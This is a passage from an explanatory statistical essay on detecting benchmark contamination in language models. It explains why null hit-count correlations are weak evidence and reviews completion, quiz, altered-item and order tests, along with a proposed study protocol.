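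4. The underlying correlation between the proxy and the score is close to zero.

If all four premises are true, contamination cannot have raised the score by much. But a correlation coefficient is evidence only for the last premise, and it is often weak evidence.

### When the inference works

Under good conditions, a null result is strong evidence. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The answers to 500 of them are on the web and in the training data, the answers to the other 500 are in neither, and the two groups are equally hard. The model gets 50% of each group right. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is:

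1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points

(The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variance of a right-or-wrong score when half the answers are right.) A leaked answer therefore raised the model's chance of answering a question correctly by at most about 6 points. Since only half the questions leaked, contamination added at most about 3 points to the total score, and nearly all of the model's 50% must come from something else.

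With two equal groups and a score near 50%, the difference between the groups equals the rank correlation, so the same result can be stated as a rho of 0 with an interval from -0.06 to 0.06. In a real study with a proxy this good and this many items, this result would be strong evidence against a large benefit from exposure, as long as the benefit varied across items.

### Equal exposure

Suppose a developer's training data contains 50 copies of a whole test file, and the copies raise the model's chance of answering each question correctly by 30 percentage points (both numbers are invented).

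| Item | Hit count | Chance of a correct answer without the copies | Chance with the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40% | 70% |
| B | 1,000 | 60% | 90% |
| C | 10,000 | 30% | 60% |
| D | 100,000 | 50% | 80% |

Contamination has raised the average from 45% to 75%. But the items are still in the same order, and the rank correlation between hit count and score is zero in both columns. The general rule is:

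covariance(hits, score) = covariance(hits, score without contamination) + covariance(hits, benefit)

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, so it is zero if one of them is the same for every item. A benefit that is equal across items therefore adds nothing to the correlation, however large the benefit is. Using a better search engine or a longer test wouldn't make the correlation detect it.

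The contaminated models in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* are a real example, since each was trained on every MATH problem the same number of times. Their gains disappeared on problems with the same wording but different numbers.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, use the same arithmetic for the opposite purpose. They tested whether language models can stand in for people in studies of AI explanations. These studies compare how well participants do with different kinds of explanation. They argue that memorised answers would raise accuracy with every kind, so the differences between kinds would remain if accuracy had room to rise. When the task was to identify professions from short biographies, the models did so well unaided that accuracy may not have had enough room to rise.

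This is a reasonable defence of a study that depends only on the differences. But a benchmark score is a level, so an equal benefit inflates it in full without affecting the correlation.

### Measurement error

Random errors in the scores weaken a correlation, just as random errors in the hit counts do. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between items, from 0 (all error) to 1 (no error). The psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom rho is named, worked out how reliability affects a correlation:

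observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the proxy × reliability of the score)

Suppose exposure and performance have a true correlation of 0.40, the proxy has a reliability of 0.4, and the score has a reliability of 0.5. The study will tend to find:

0.40 × √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.40 × 0.447 = 0.18

The formula applies exactly to ordinary correlations and approximately to rank correlations. It assumes that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the same effect and notes that more observations alone do not remove it. With more items, the estimate would converge on 0.18, not 0.40.

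Those reliabilities are invented, but they aren't especially pessimistic. A proxy with a reliability of 0.4 has a correlation of √0.4, or 0.63, with real exposure. Mozafari and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.41 between Wikipedia page views and corpus counts for common people, places and products. If hit counts tracked exposure no better than that, the true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.40 × 0.41 × √0.5, or 0.12.

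Scores can be unreliable too. In the idiom study, the two raters' agreement on accuracy was 0.417. If we treat this as the reliability of one rater's marks, the observed correlation between exposure and those marks would be only √0.417, or about 65%, of the true correlation between exposure and accuracy, even if exposure were measured perfectly.

The same correction applies to intervals. With 200 items and an observed rho of 0, the 95% interval runs from -0.14 to 0.14. Dividing both ends by 0.447 widens it to -0.32 to 0.32, so correlations of about 0.3 between exposure and performance would still be possible.

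### Too few items

The power of a study is its probability of finding a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size exists. For a correlation of 0.18, the Fisher scale used for the idiom study gives:

z = ½ ln(1.18 / 0.82) = 0.182

The standard error of an ordinary correlation on the Fisher z scale is 1/√(n - 3), and a result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

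| Items | Standard error | Expected distance from zero | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.146 | 0.182 / 0.146 = 1.25 standard errors | 24% |
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.182 / 0.071 = 2.55 standard errors | 72% |

The power is slightly lower for rank correlations. A study with 50 items would therefore miss the correlation about three times in four, and one with 200 items would miss it more than once in four. Raising the power to 80% would take about 240 items.

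Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial's investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited only 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

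In another of Altman and Bland's examples, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had found a significant benefit, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Small contamination checks could mislead in the same way, with most finding no significant effect even though the effect is real.

#### How much contamination could an audit miss?

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, apply this reasoning to tests that compare a benchmark with items known to be clean. They point out that "no evidence" can mean either a clean benchmark or a test with little power. For a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, they estimate the smallest share of contaminated items that it could detect:

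smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items, and e is the average difference between seen and unseen items on whatever the test measures, in standard deviations of the unseen items. If e is 0.5 and m is 200, the smallest detectable share is 2.486 / (0.5 × 14.1), or 35%. In that case, if a quarter of a benchmark's items were in the training data, the test would still miss the contamination about 45% of the time.

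Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for planning small audits. It failed in all nine of their settings that met the conditions for a fair trial. Simulating the planned test gave safer estimates. Both approaches need samples of seen and unseen items to measure e, and researchers who use hit counts on a closed model rarely have such samples.

### Patterns that hide a real benefit

A study can have plenty of items and accurate measurements and still find nothing, because of how scores relate to exposure.

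When most answers are right, exposure can prevent most of the remaining errors without producing much of a correlation. Suppose a model gets 94 of the 100 rarest items right and 98 of the 100 most common, and the whole difference comes from exposure. Exposure has then prevented two thirds of the errors that the model would have made on the common items. But the difference is only four answers, and the correlation is:

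0.04 × 0.5 / √(0.96 × 0.04) = 0.10

A study of 200 items would detect a correlation this small less than a third of the time. A correlation would also be hard to detect with the human ratings in the idiom study, because most of them were near the maximum.

#### Opposing effects

Common phrases may be harder to explain because they have more meanings, and this could cancel a benefit from exposure. If we put all the measurements on a standard scale and assume that hit counts measure exposure perfectly, then:

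observed correlation = effect of exposure + (effect of ambiguity × correlation between ambiguity and hits)

Suppose exposure has an effect of 0.25, ambiguity has an effect of -0.50, and the correlation between ambiguity and hits is 0.50. The observed correlation is then 0.25 + (-0.50 × 0.50) = 0.

A larger study would make this worse, because it would put a narrower interval around the wrong answer. Measuring each phrase's ambiguity helps, for instance by counting its dictionary senses. In this example, the correlation between hits and score among equally ambiguous phrases would be 0.23.

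The idiom study is particularly open to this problem. Gluck and colleagues chose their source partly because it includes phrases that are idiomatic only in some situations. That choice makes sense for testing explanations, but it also means that phrases with higher hit counts are likely to be more ambiguous.

#### Scores that rise and then fall

Rank correlations measure whether one quantity tends to consistently rise or fall as another rises. They can miss a relationship that changes direction, as in this invented example.

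| Items grouped by hit count | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fewest hits | 60 |
| Second group | 75 |
| Middle group | 85 |
| Fourth group | 75 |
| Most hits | 60 |

The rank correlation across the groups is zero, although the scores differ by up to 25 points. This could happen if a model has seen too little of the rarest phrases and the most common ones are ambiguous. Gluck and colleagues describe a weaker version of this pattern in their data, a "bell curve" in GPT's similarity scores and accuracy ratings that peaks in the second quarter. A plot of scores against hit counts would show such a pattern.

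### "Not significant" does not mean "close to zero"

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true correlation were exactly zero. If the data would not be surprising, the true correlation may be zero or any other value in the confidence interval. In these two invented studies, the correlation is not significant.

| Items | Observed rho | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 | -0.33 to 0.41 |
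| 2,000 | 0.02 | -0.03 to 0.07 |

Only the larger study shows that the correlation is small. The smaller study's result is compatible with a positive correlation stronger than most in this field, and also with a fairly strong negative one.

Researchers often confuse the two situations. For *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing that there was no effect.

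### Testing whether a correlation is small enough

A study can show that a correlation is too small to matter, but not that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method. Before looking at the results, the researchers choose a lower and an upper bound for the correlations they consider too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests. If they can reject both a correlation at or below the lower bound and one at or above the upper bound, they conclude that the true correlation lies between the bounds. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds.

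Together with an ordinary significance test, this gives four possible outcomes:

- equivalent to zero for practical purposes, and not significantly different from it
- significantly different from zero, but too small to matter
- significantly different from zero, and possibly large enough to matter
- undetermined, because the data are compatible both with zero and with a correlation that matters

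Gluck and colleagues set no bounds for what counts as a negligible correlation. It is too late to choose them now for a proper test, but ±0.10 can serve as an illustration. If there were 200 idioms, both correlations between hit counts and similarity scores are significantly different from zero and possibly large enough to matter, while the correlation between hit counts and generation likelihood is inconclusive. None of the three supports the claim of "no association whatsoever".

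Contamination predicts a positive correlation, though, so a researcher may need only the test against the upper bound. Lakens allows for this. For generation likelihood, where rho was -0.030 and the standard error was 0.0734, the calculation is:

(-0.030 - 0.100) / 0.0734 = -1.77

The test statistic is below the critical value of -1.645, so we can reject a correlation of 0.10 or more. The hit-count correlations pass the same test by a wider margin. This test addresses Gluck and colleagues' question better than their own wording does, but it applies only to the observed correlation and doesn't correct for measurement error or opposing effects.

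#### How to choose the bound

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest setting the bounds by working backwards from the explanation under test. Their example is a drug that halves the force of a muscle, possibly by making it more acidic. If earlier work shows that halving the force takes a change of about 0.3 pH units, researchers could set the bounds at ±0.1. A change within those bounds would be too small to explain the loss of force.

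The same approach works for contamination. Suppose a researcher wants to rule out an inflation of 3 points in a score of about 50%, and thinks that half the items may have leaked. The leaked items would then have gained 6 points each, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.06 for a perfect proxy. A proxy with a reliability of 0.4 would reduce this to 0.06 × 0.63, or 0.038. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a correlation of that size with a one-sided test, the study would need about:

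(2.487 / 0.038)² = 4,300 items

Few benchmarks are that large. When researchers have no basis for choosing a bound, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have enough power to detect. For 200 items and a one-sided test with 80% power, that is a correlation of about 0.18. In the measurement error example above, a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.18, so passing this test would rule out only true correlations above about 0.40.

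Two-sided tests need even more items. Shieh (2021) calculates in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* that the usual pair of tests cannot establish that a correlation lies within ±0.10 with fewer than 279 items, even if the observed correlation is exactly zero. For bounds of ±0.05, the minimum is 1,091. Shieh proposes a replacement that avoids this problem, but a small sample still gives an imprecise estimate of the correlation.

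### How far should a null result move a suspicion?

Bayes' rule gives the answer if we can estimate how often the test finds nothing in clean and contaminated cases. Suppose it finds nothing in 95% of clean cases and 70% of contaminated ones, and that we start with a 50% suspicion that contamination raised the score. After a null result, the suspicion is:

(0.50 × 0.70) / (0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.35 / 0.825 = 42%

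The null result barely changes our minds, because it was likely whether or not the model was contaminated. Someone who started with a 90% suspicion of contamination would end with 87%. If the test missed only 10% of contaminated cases instead of 70%, a null result would cut the 50% suspicion to about 10%.

These rates are invented, but a miss rate of 70% is easy to reach. Suppose that in 40% of contaminated cases, the whole test file leaked and every item had equal exposure. The test would find nothing in about 95% of these, just as it does in clean cases. In the other 60%, exposure varied, and the test misses about half (53%) because of measurement error and small samples. Together:

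0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.53 = 0.70

More items and a better proxy would improve only the second part. Even if the test caught every case with varied exposure, it would still miss 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%, of all contaminated cases. A null result would then lower a 50% probability of contamination to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.95), or 29%, and improving the correlation could not lower it further.

### Would a positive correlation prove contamination?

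A positive correlation would be evidence for contamination, but it can also appear when no test item has leaked. Questions about popular material may be easier, or the model may have learned the material from ordinary text.

Suppose a positive correlation appears in 50% of contaminated cases and, for these other reasons, in 25% of clean ones. Finding one would raise the probability of contamination from 50% to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.25), or 67%. That is a larger change than the null result produced, but it still leaves a one in three chance that the benchmark is clean.

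The size of a positive correlation is also hard to interpret, because measurement error makes it too small and popularity can make it too large. Correcting only for measurement error could make a modest effect of popularity look like a strong effect of contamination.

### How researchers word null results

Several papers accurately state the limits of their check and then draw a conclusion that goes beyond those limits. In the idiom study, Gluck and colleagues say they "cannot make claims about what data the LLMs may have seen", but then report "no correlation" in bold type.

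#### Failing to make a model recite

Nori, King and colleagues (2023) were more careful in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. GPT-4 had scored about 87% on official practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. To look for memorisation, they prompted it to reproduce test items and measured how closely its output matched the originals. They describe this method as having "high precision but unknown recall", meaning that a close match is very probably a memorised text, but nobody knows what share of memorised texts the method finds.

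GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading test, almost perfectly 17% of the time, but it never reproduced even half of a licensing question. Nori and colleagues stress that GPT-4 may still have seen the licensing questions, but call it "unlikely" that the official content was in its training data.

The paywall on the questions and the large number of items checked both support that conclusion. If GPT-4 had memorised the licensing questions as well as it had memorised SQuAD, and each question had an independent 17% chance of a near-perfect match, the chance of no matches in 20 questions would be 0.83²⁰, or about 2%. The check is therefore good evidence against heavy memorisation. It is weak evidence against light exposure, because SQuAD is a widely copied public dataset, and a model that had seen a paywalled exam once or twice might recite none of it.

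Kenny and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from much less evidence. For each kind of explanation in a film-recommendation study published in 2000, they asked GPT-4o 30 times to recall the average rating. The correlation between its answers and the published averages was 0.208. They warn that failing to elicit a result does not establish that it was absent from the training data, but they conclude that memorisation "was unlikely an issue".

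The original study had 21 kinds of explanation, and Kenny and colleagues used six of them in their main experiment. The 95% interval for the correlation would be about -0.25 to 0.59 if the check covered all 21, and about -0.73 to 0.87 if it covered only the six. In either case, GPT-4o could have known a good deal about the published results.

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, gives a reason to be cautious about negative results. One common check is to give a model the first 60% of a problem and see whether it continues word for word. According to earlier work that Anand cites, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this for 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. A later model, which DeepSeek built by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, did it for only 2.6%. The later model may have lost the ability to recite the leaked problems but kept some benefit from them, although Anand says this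 isn't proven. Anand advises readers to "treat a negative result as weak evidence".

#### Saying what the check could have found

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) allows an inconclusive verdict for CoDeC, the method that compares likelihoods with and without an extra example. Scores above 80% count as contaminated, scores below 60% as not contaminated, and scores in between as inconclusive. Even so, Shihab and colleagues report that only 201 of the study's 335 verdicts, across several methods and 25 models, were correct.

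Shihab and colleagues therefore want every null result reported with the test's power and the checks on its assumptions. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes looking for contamination in a model's internal activity, similarly asks for negative results to come with "a stated detection floor", the smallest effect that the test would probably have found. For a rank correlation across 200 items, with 80% power and the usual two-sided test, the floor is about 0.20. Researchers could then report that they found no correlation and that their test had an 80% chance of detecting one of about 0.20.

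## Which further tests can show whether the items were seen?

If the correlation between hit counts and scores is inconclusive, researchers still don't know whether the model saw the items in training or whether that raised its score. They can investigate both questions by testing the model's behaviour instead of searching the web. All four tests in this table can work even if the model saw every item equally often, a case in which the correlation test would fail.

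| Test | What the researcher does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Gives the model the start of an item and compares its continuation with the original | Items the model has seen but can't recite |
| Quiz | Asks the model to pick the original from several reworded versions | Copies that leaked in other words |
| Altered items | Compares scores on the original items and on changed versions | Benefits that carry over to the changed versions |
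| Order test | Compares the probability of the published order with that of random orders | Items that leaked one at a time |

The order test needs token probabilities. The others need only the model's answers, so they also work on closed models.

### Completing an item from its opening words

The 54.6% completion rate that Anand cites for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared MATH-500, which had been online for years, with a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models in this table.

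| Part of the problem shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 80% | 65.8% | 17.8% | 5% | 5% |
| First 60% | 54.6% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| First 40% | 39.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

The new problems show how often a model can succeed by guessing. With 80% of the text visible, both models completed 5%, so a few matches at that length are weak evidence of a leak. With 60% visible, neither completed any of the 100, which puts the rate of lucky guesses below about 3%. Llama's low rate on MATH-500 shows that those problems aren't easy to guess either. Qwen's 54.6% is hard to explain without a leak.

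Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of the question. This is limited evidence that the answers had leaked too, because once Qwen had filled in the rest of a question from memory, it could have worked out the answer.

For reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, a failure to recite test items is even weaker evidence that the model never saw them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning conceals the traces of earlier contamination. It also reports that existing detectors found little sign of contamination after an advanced reasoning model was trained on test questions with worked reasoning.

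### Picking out the original wording

*Data Contamination Quiz*, by Golchin and Surdeanu, uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognises an item. Recognising a text is easier than reciting it, and developers often try to stop their models from reproducing copyrighted text. GPT-4 rewrites each item several times, replacing some words with synonyms. The model under test then has to pick the original from a list that also includes three rewritten versions and a "none of these" option.

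Models favour some answer positions regardless of what the options contain, so Golchin and Surdeanu first measured this bias with a quiz that offered only rewritten versions of each item and a "none" option. On 100 items from AG News, a collection of news articles, GPT-4 chose option A 29 times and "none" 71 times, and never chose B, C or D. They then put the original items in the positions GPT-4 had never chosen. With the original in position B, GPT-4 chose B 88 times.

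The method was tested by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets newer than the models. The models were then quizzed on sets of 100 items in which all, half or none came from the fine-tuning items.

| Items the quiz flagged, out of 100 | All seen | Half seen | None seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 87 | 49 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 70 | 48 | 5 |
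| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 85 | 48 | 2 |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 74 | 47 | 2 |

A completion test on the same items flagged at most one in 100. But the quiz is better at estimating how much of a dataset leaked than at identifying which items did. When half the AuTexTification items were seen, the reported precision and recall imply that GPT-3.5 picked the original for 35 of the 50 seen items and 13 of the 50 unseen ones. The total of 48 is close to the true 50 only because the 15 misses and 13 false alarms nearly cancelled out. A researcher correlating exposure with scores item by item would have mislabelled 28 of the 100 items. As in the LogProber experiments, the models had trained on these items shortly before the test.

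#### The CresOWLve quiz

*CRESOWLVE* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao et al., April 2026) used the quiz to investigate why Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on puzzles in Russian than in English translation. The benchmark has 2,061 puzzles, in both languages, from the Russian television game *What? Where? When?*. The researchers quizzed the model on 580 puzzles that it had solved only in Russian, using four options instead of five. In three runs, it picked the original wording 72%, 73% and 74% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

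The 25% chance baseline is too high. When every version was a rewritten one, Gemini chose each of the two positions later used for the originals only about 9% of the time. Using the original wording raised that rate to 73%.

This is good evidence that Gemini could tell the originals from the rewrites, but it might have done so without having seen the originals before. Puzzles written by a person may read more naturally than versions with synonyms swapped in. The game is still on air, so the researchers could check this with puzzles aired after Gemini's training cutoff. They could also quiz Gemini on the Russian versions of puzzles it solved only in English. If it recognised those just as often, memory would be a poor explanation for its better results in Russian.

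### Comparing original and altered items

Even if a model recognises an item, exposure may not have raised its score. To test whether it did, researchers can change each item so that a remembered answer no longer works, for example by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) combined this with a completion test in June 2026. Their study is the closest parallel to the idiom study because riddles, like idioms, are short, widely shared and often not meant literally. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

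Nine models answered every riddle ten times, without extended reasoning. They got 84.9% of the originals right but 50.7% of the altered versions. The 100 people tested, who each answered six riddles, got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right, so the altered versions are not harder in themselves. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions, the models had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

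#### Did memorisation explain the gap?

The models might have memorized these riddles, or they might have learned that riddles usually contain a trick. To distinguish these explanations, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asked it to continue. In a pilot, 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, and 60% left mostly stock endings to complete, such as "How is that possible?". They scored each continuation with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and counted scores of at least 0.8 as near-verbatim.

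| Model | Near-verbatim completions | Correct on originals | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
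| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Across the nine models, the rank correlation between completions and accuracy on the originals is 0.88. This could simply be because stronger models both remember more and reason better. The analysis of individual riddles is more convincing. It estimated how accuracy changes with a model's recall of a riddle, adjusting for each model's overall ability and each riddle's difficulty. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original riddle (95% interval 1.10 to 1.84) but 0.76 times as high on the altered one (0.64 to 0.90).

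Higher recall scores went with a rise in accuracy from the average of about 85% to 89% on the original riddles, and a fall from the average of about 51% to 44% on the altered versions. If the recall score only reflected easy riddles or capable models, higher scores should have gone with higher accuracy on both. The opposite changes in accuracy suggest that the models were retrieving remembered answers.

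Recall doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, though. The same odds ratios imply that when recall is one standard deviation below average, models still solve about 80% of the originals and 58% of the altered versions. A general habit of expecting tricks could explain the remaining 22 points, as could memories that the completion test missed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same number of riddles but scored 34.6% and 86.0% on the altered versions, so a model that has memorised a riddle evidently doesn't have to rely on the memory.

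#### Weak points in the design

Fascendini and colleagues say that a model can complete these riddles only by retrieving them, but some good guesses would also pass their threshold. One riddle begins "I have cities, but no houses; forests," and ends "but no trees; and water, but no fish. What am I?" A model that had never seen it might continue "but no trees; and rivers, but no water. What am I?" That matches nine of the 11 words in order and scores 0.82, which counts as near-verbatim. Running the test on newly written riddles would show how often guesses pass.

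The gap between scores on the original and altered riddles can also overstate how much contamination inflated the original score. Suppose a model with no memory of the riddles would get 60% of both versions right. If memory raises its score on the originals to 85% and misleads it on the altered ones, lowering that score to 50%, the gap is 35 points but the inflation is 25.

Altering the items can also hide inflated scores. If a benefit carries over to the changed items, as it did between the two halves of the mystery-story benchmark MuSR, there will be no gap between scores on the original and changed items.

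Altering the item is less useful for idioms, because a model could have learned them from ordinary use. Suppose a researcher asks a model what "he kicked the bucket" means in a sentence about spilled paint. If it answers "he died", it knows the idiom but may not have seen the item. Asking it to complete "kick the..." has the same problem. A quiz on the wording of the explanations would be better, since ordinary use of an idiom doesn't teach a model how a particular website defined it.

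### Testing the published order

Oren and colleagues proposed the order test in 2023. If the order of a benchmark's items is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than a random one. The researcher calculates the log-likelihood of the whole file in its published order and in many random orders. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random orders at least as probable) / (1 + number of random orders)

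If the published order beats all of 99 random ones, p is 1/100.

This test complements the hit-count test well because it can detect the leak of a whole file, which probably happened with Baidu's ERNIE model. But as *Excess Separability* points out, it can't detect paraphrases, copies in another format or items that leaked one at a time. Golchin and Surdeanu object that the training data may not preserve the items' order on the web. That would make the test miss a leak, but wouldn't cause a false alarm.

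False alarms can occur if the order of the items isn't arbitrary. Lists of idioms are often alphabetical, and a model may prefer alphabetical order without having seen the list. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, also doubt that the order is arbitrary for coding and reasoning tasks.

### Which assumptions behind these tests hold?

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and found eight assumptions behind the methods that don't search the training data.

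| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Seen texts are more probable than unseen ones | Close to chance on pretraining data |
| A seen text is more probable than a slightly changed version | Fails on the Pile; a rarer synonym also lowers the probability |
| A seen text is more probable to this model than to one that hasn't seen it | Close to chance in several fields |
| A model can recite what it has seen | Usually takes repeated exposure |
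| A model can fill in a missing name or date from a seen text | Not tested |
| A model's continuations vary less after a seen opening | Close to chance on pretraining data |
| A model can produce items when given the dataset's name | Fails if the training data separated the name from the items |
| Scores drop when the items change | Not tested |

Fu and colleagues tested the first, fourth and sixth assumptions, using up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from the same source. For Pythia and OLMo 2, the average AUC on pretraining data ranged from 49% to 53% across the sources they show, where 50% is chance. Results on fine-tuning data varied much more. Perplexity reached an AUC of 99.4% on one medical dataset and 58.9% on another. They suspect that models mostly learn general patterns in pretraining instead of individual texts.

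To check the fourth assumption, they gave the model the true text and counted how many of the text's tokens were among the model's 5, 15 or 25 most likely predictions. A model can pass that test on most ordinary sentences, but continuing a problem word for word is much harder, so their check doesn't directly discredit completion tests.

In another comparison, the seen and unseen texts came from different sources. Perplexity seemed to identify the seen texts very well when they came from the more predictable source, but did worse than chance when they came from the less predictable one, because it was picking up the difference between sources rather than exposure.

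### Fresh test items need their own check

The same problem affects any comparison between a benchmark and a new set of items meant to match it, such as GSM8K and GSM1k. In August 2026, *Excess Separability* argued that researchers should first train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from their text alone, without using the model under test. If the sets match and each has 200 items, the classifier should get about 50% right, give or take 5 points. If it does much better, the sets differ in some way besides exposure, and that difference might explain a gap in the scores.

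Shihab and colleagues required this check, and six of their own comparisons failed it because the seen and unseen texts came from different corpora. When they trained a model on answers alone, the apparent signs of contamination were only the drift that further training causes anyway. They established this by comparing the model with matching copies trained on clean text.

Comparing a dataset with texts the model is known not to have seen can reveal contamination if the two sets are well matched. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* tested a method of this kind that combines many weak signals across a dataset. The method was right in 28 of 32 trials when both sets came from the same source, but it gave false alarms when the sets differed.

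Two sets of problems can read alike and still differ in difficulty, so researchers need success rates from people or older models as well as a text-only check. The easiest solution is to keep a random part of every new benchmark private, so that the public and private parts differ only by chance.

### A protocol for a hit-count study

Taking idioms as the example, a researcher could plan the study like this:

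1. **Fix the smallest effect of interest.** Decide before seeing any results how large a benefit would matter, set the bounds accordingly, and simulate the analysis to find out how many idioms it needs.
2. **Search for the idiom with its explanation.** Include the idiom's different forms and a few distinctive words from the explanation. Read a sample of the pages, and exclude those from after the training cutoff.
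3. **Include known-seen and known-new items.** An open model such as Olmo 3 can supply explanations that are certainly in its training data. For the known-new items, write fresh explanations of the same idioms and keep them offline. Closed models rarely offer known-seen items, so test the method on an open model first. If it can't separate the two groups there, a null result on a closed model means very little.
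4. **Check that the groups match.** Run a text-only classifier on the published and fresh explanations, and rewrite the fresh ones if it can tell them apart.
5. **Quiz the model on the explanations.** Ask it to pick the published wording from several paraphrases, then do the same with the fresh explanations. If it recognises published explanations with few hits as often as those with many, the hit count is a poor proxy or exposure was nearly equal.
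6. **Control for length and difficulty.** Estimate score = a + b × log₁₀(pages) + c × length + d × difficulty, where difficulty is the share of people who explain the idiom wrongly. Here b is the change in score for ten times as many pages.
7. **Report intervals and what the study could have detected.** Count each idiom once, even if the model explained it ten times. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends also recording what counts as contamination, what access the researchers had, how they calibrated the test, how often it gives false alarms, and how long before the training cutoff the benchmark came out.

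A null result might then read: "Across 600 idioms, the score rose by 0.4 points for every tenfold increase in pages (95% interval -0.9 to 1.7). The study had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 1.9 points. The model picked the published explanation in 27% of cases and the fresh one in 25% (difference 2 points, 95% interval -3 to 7)."
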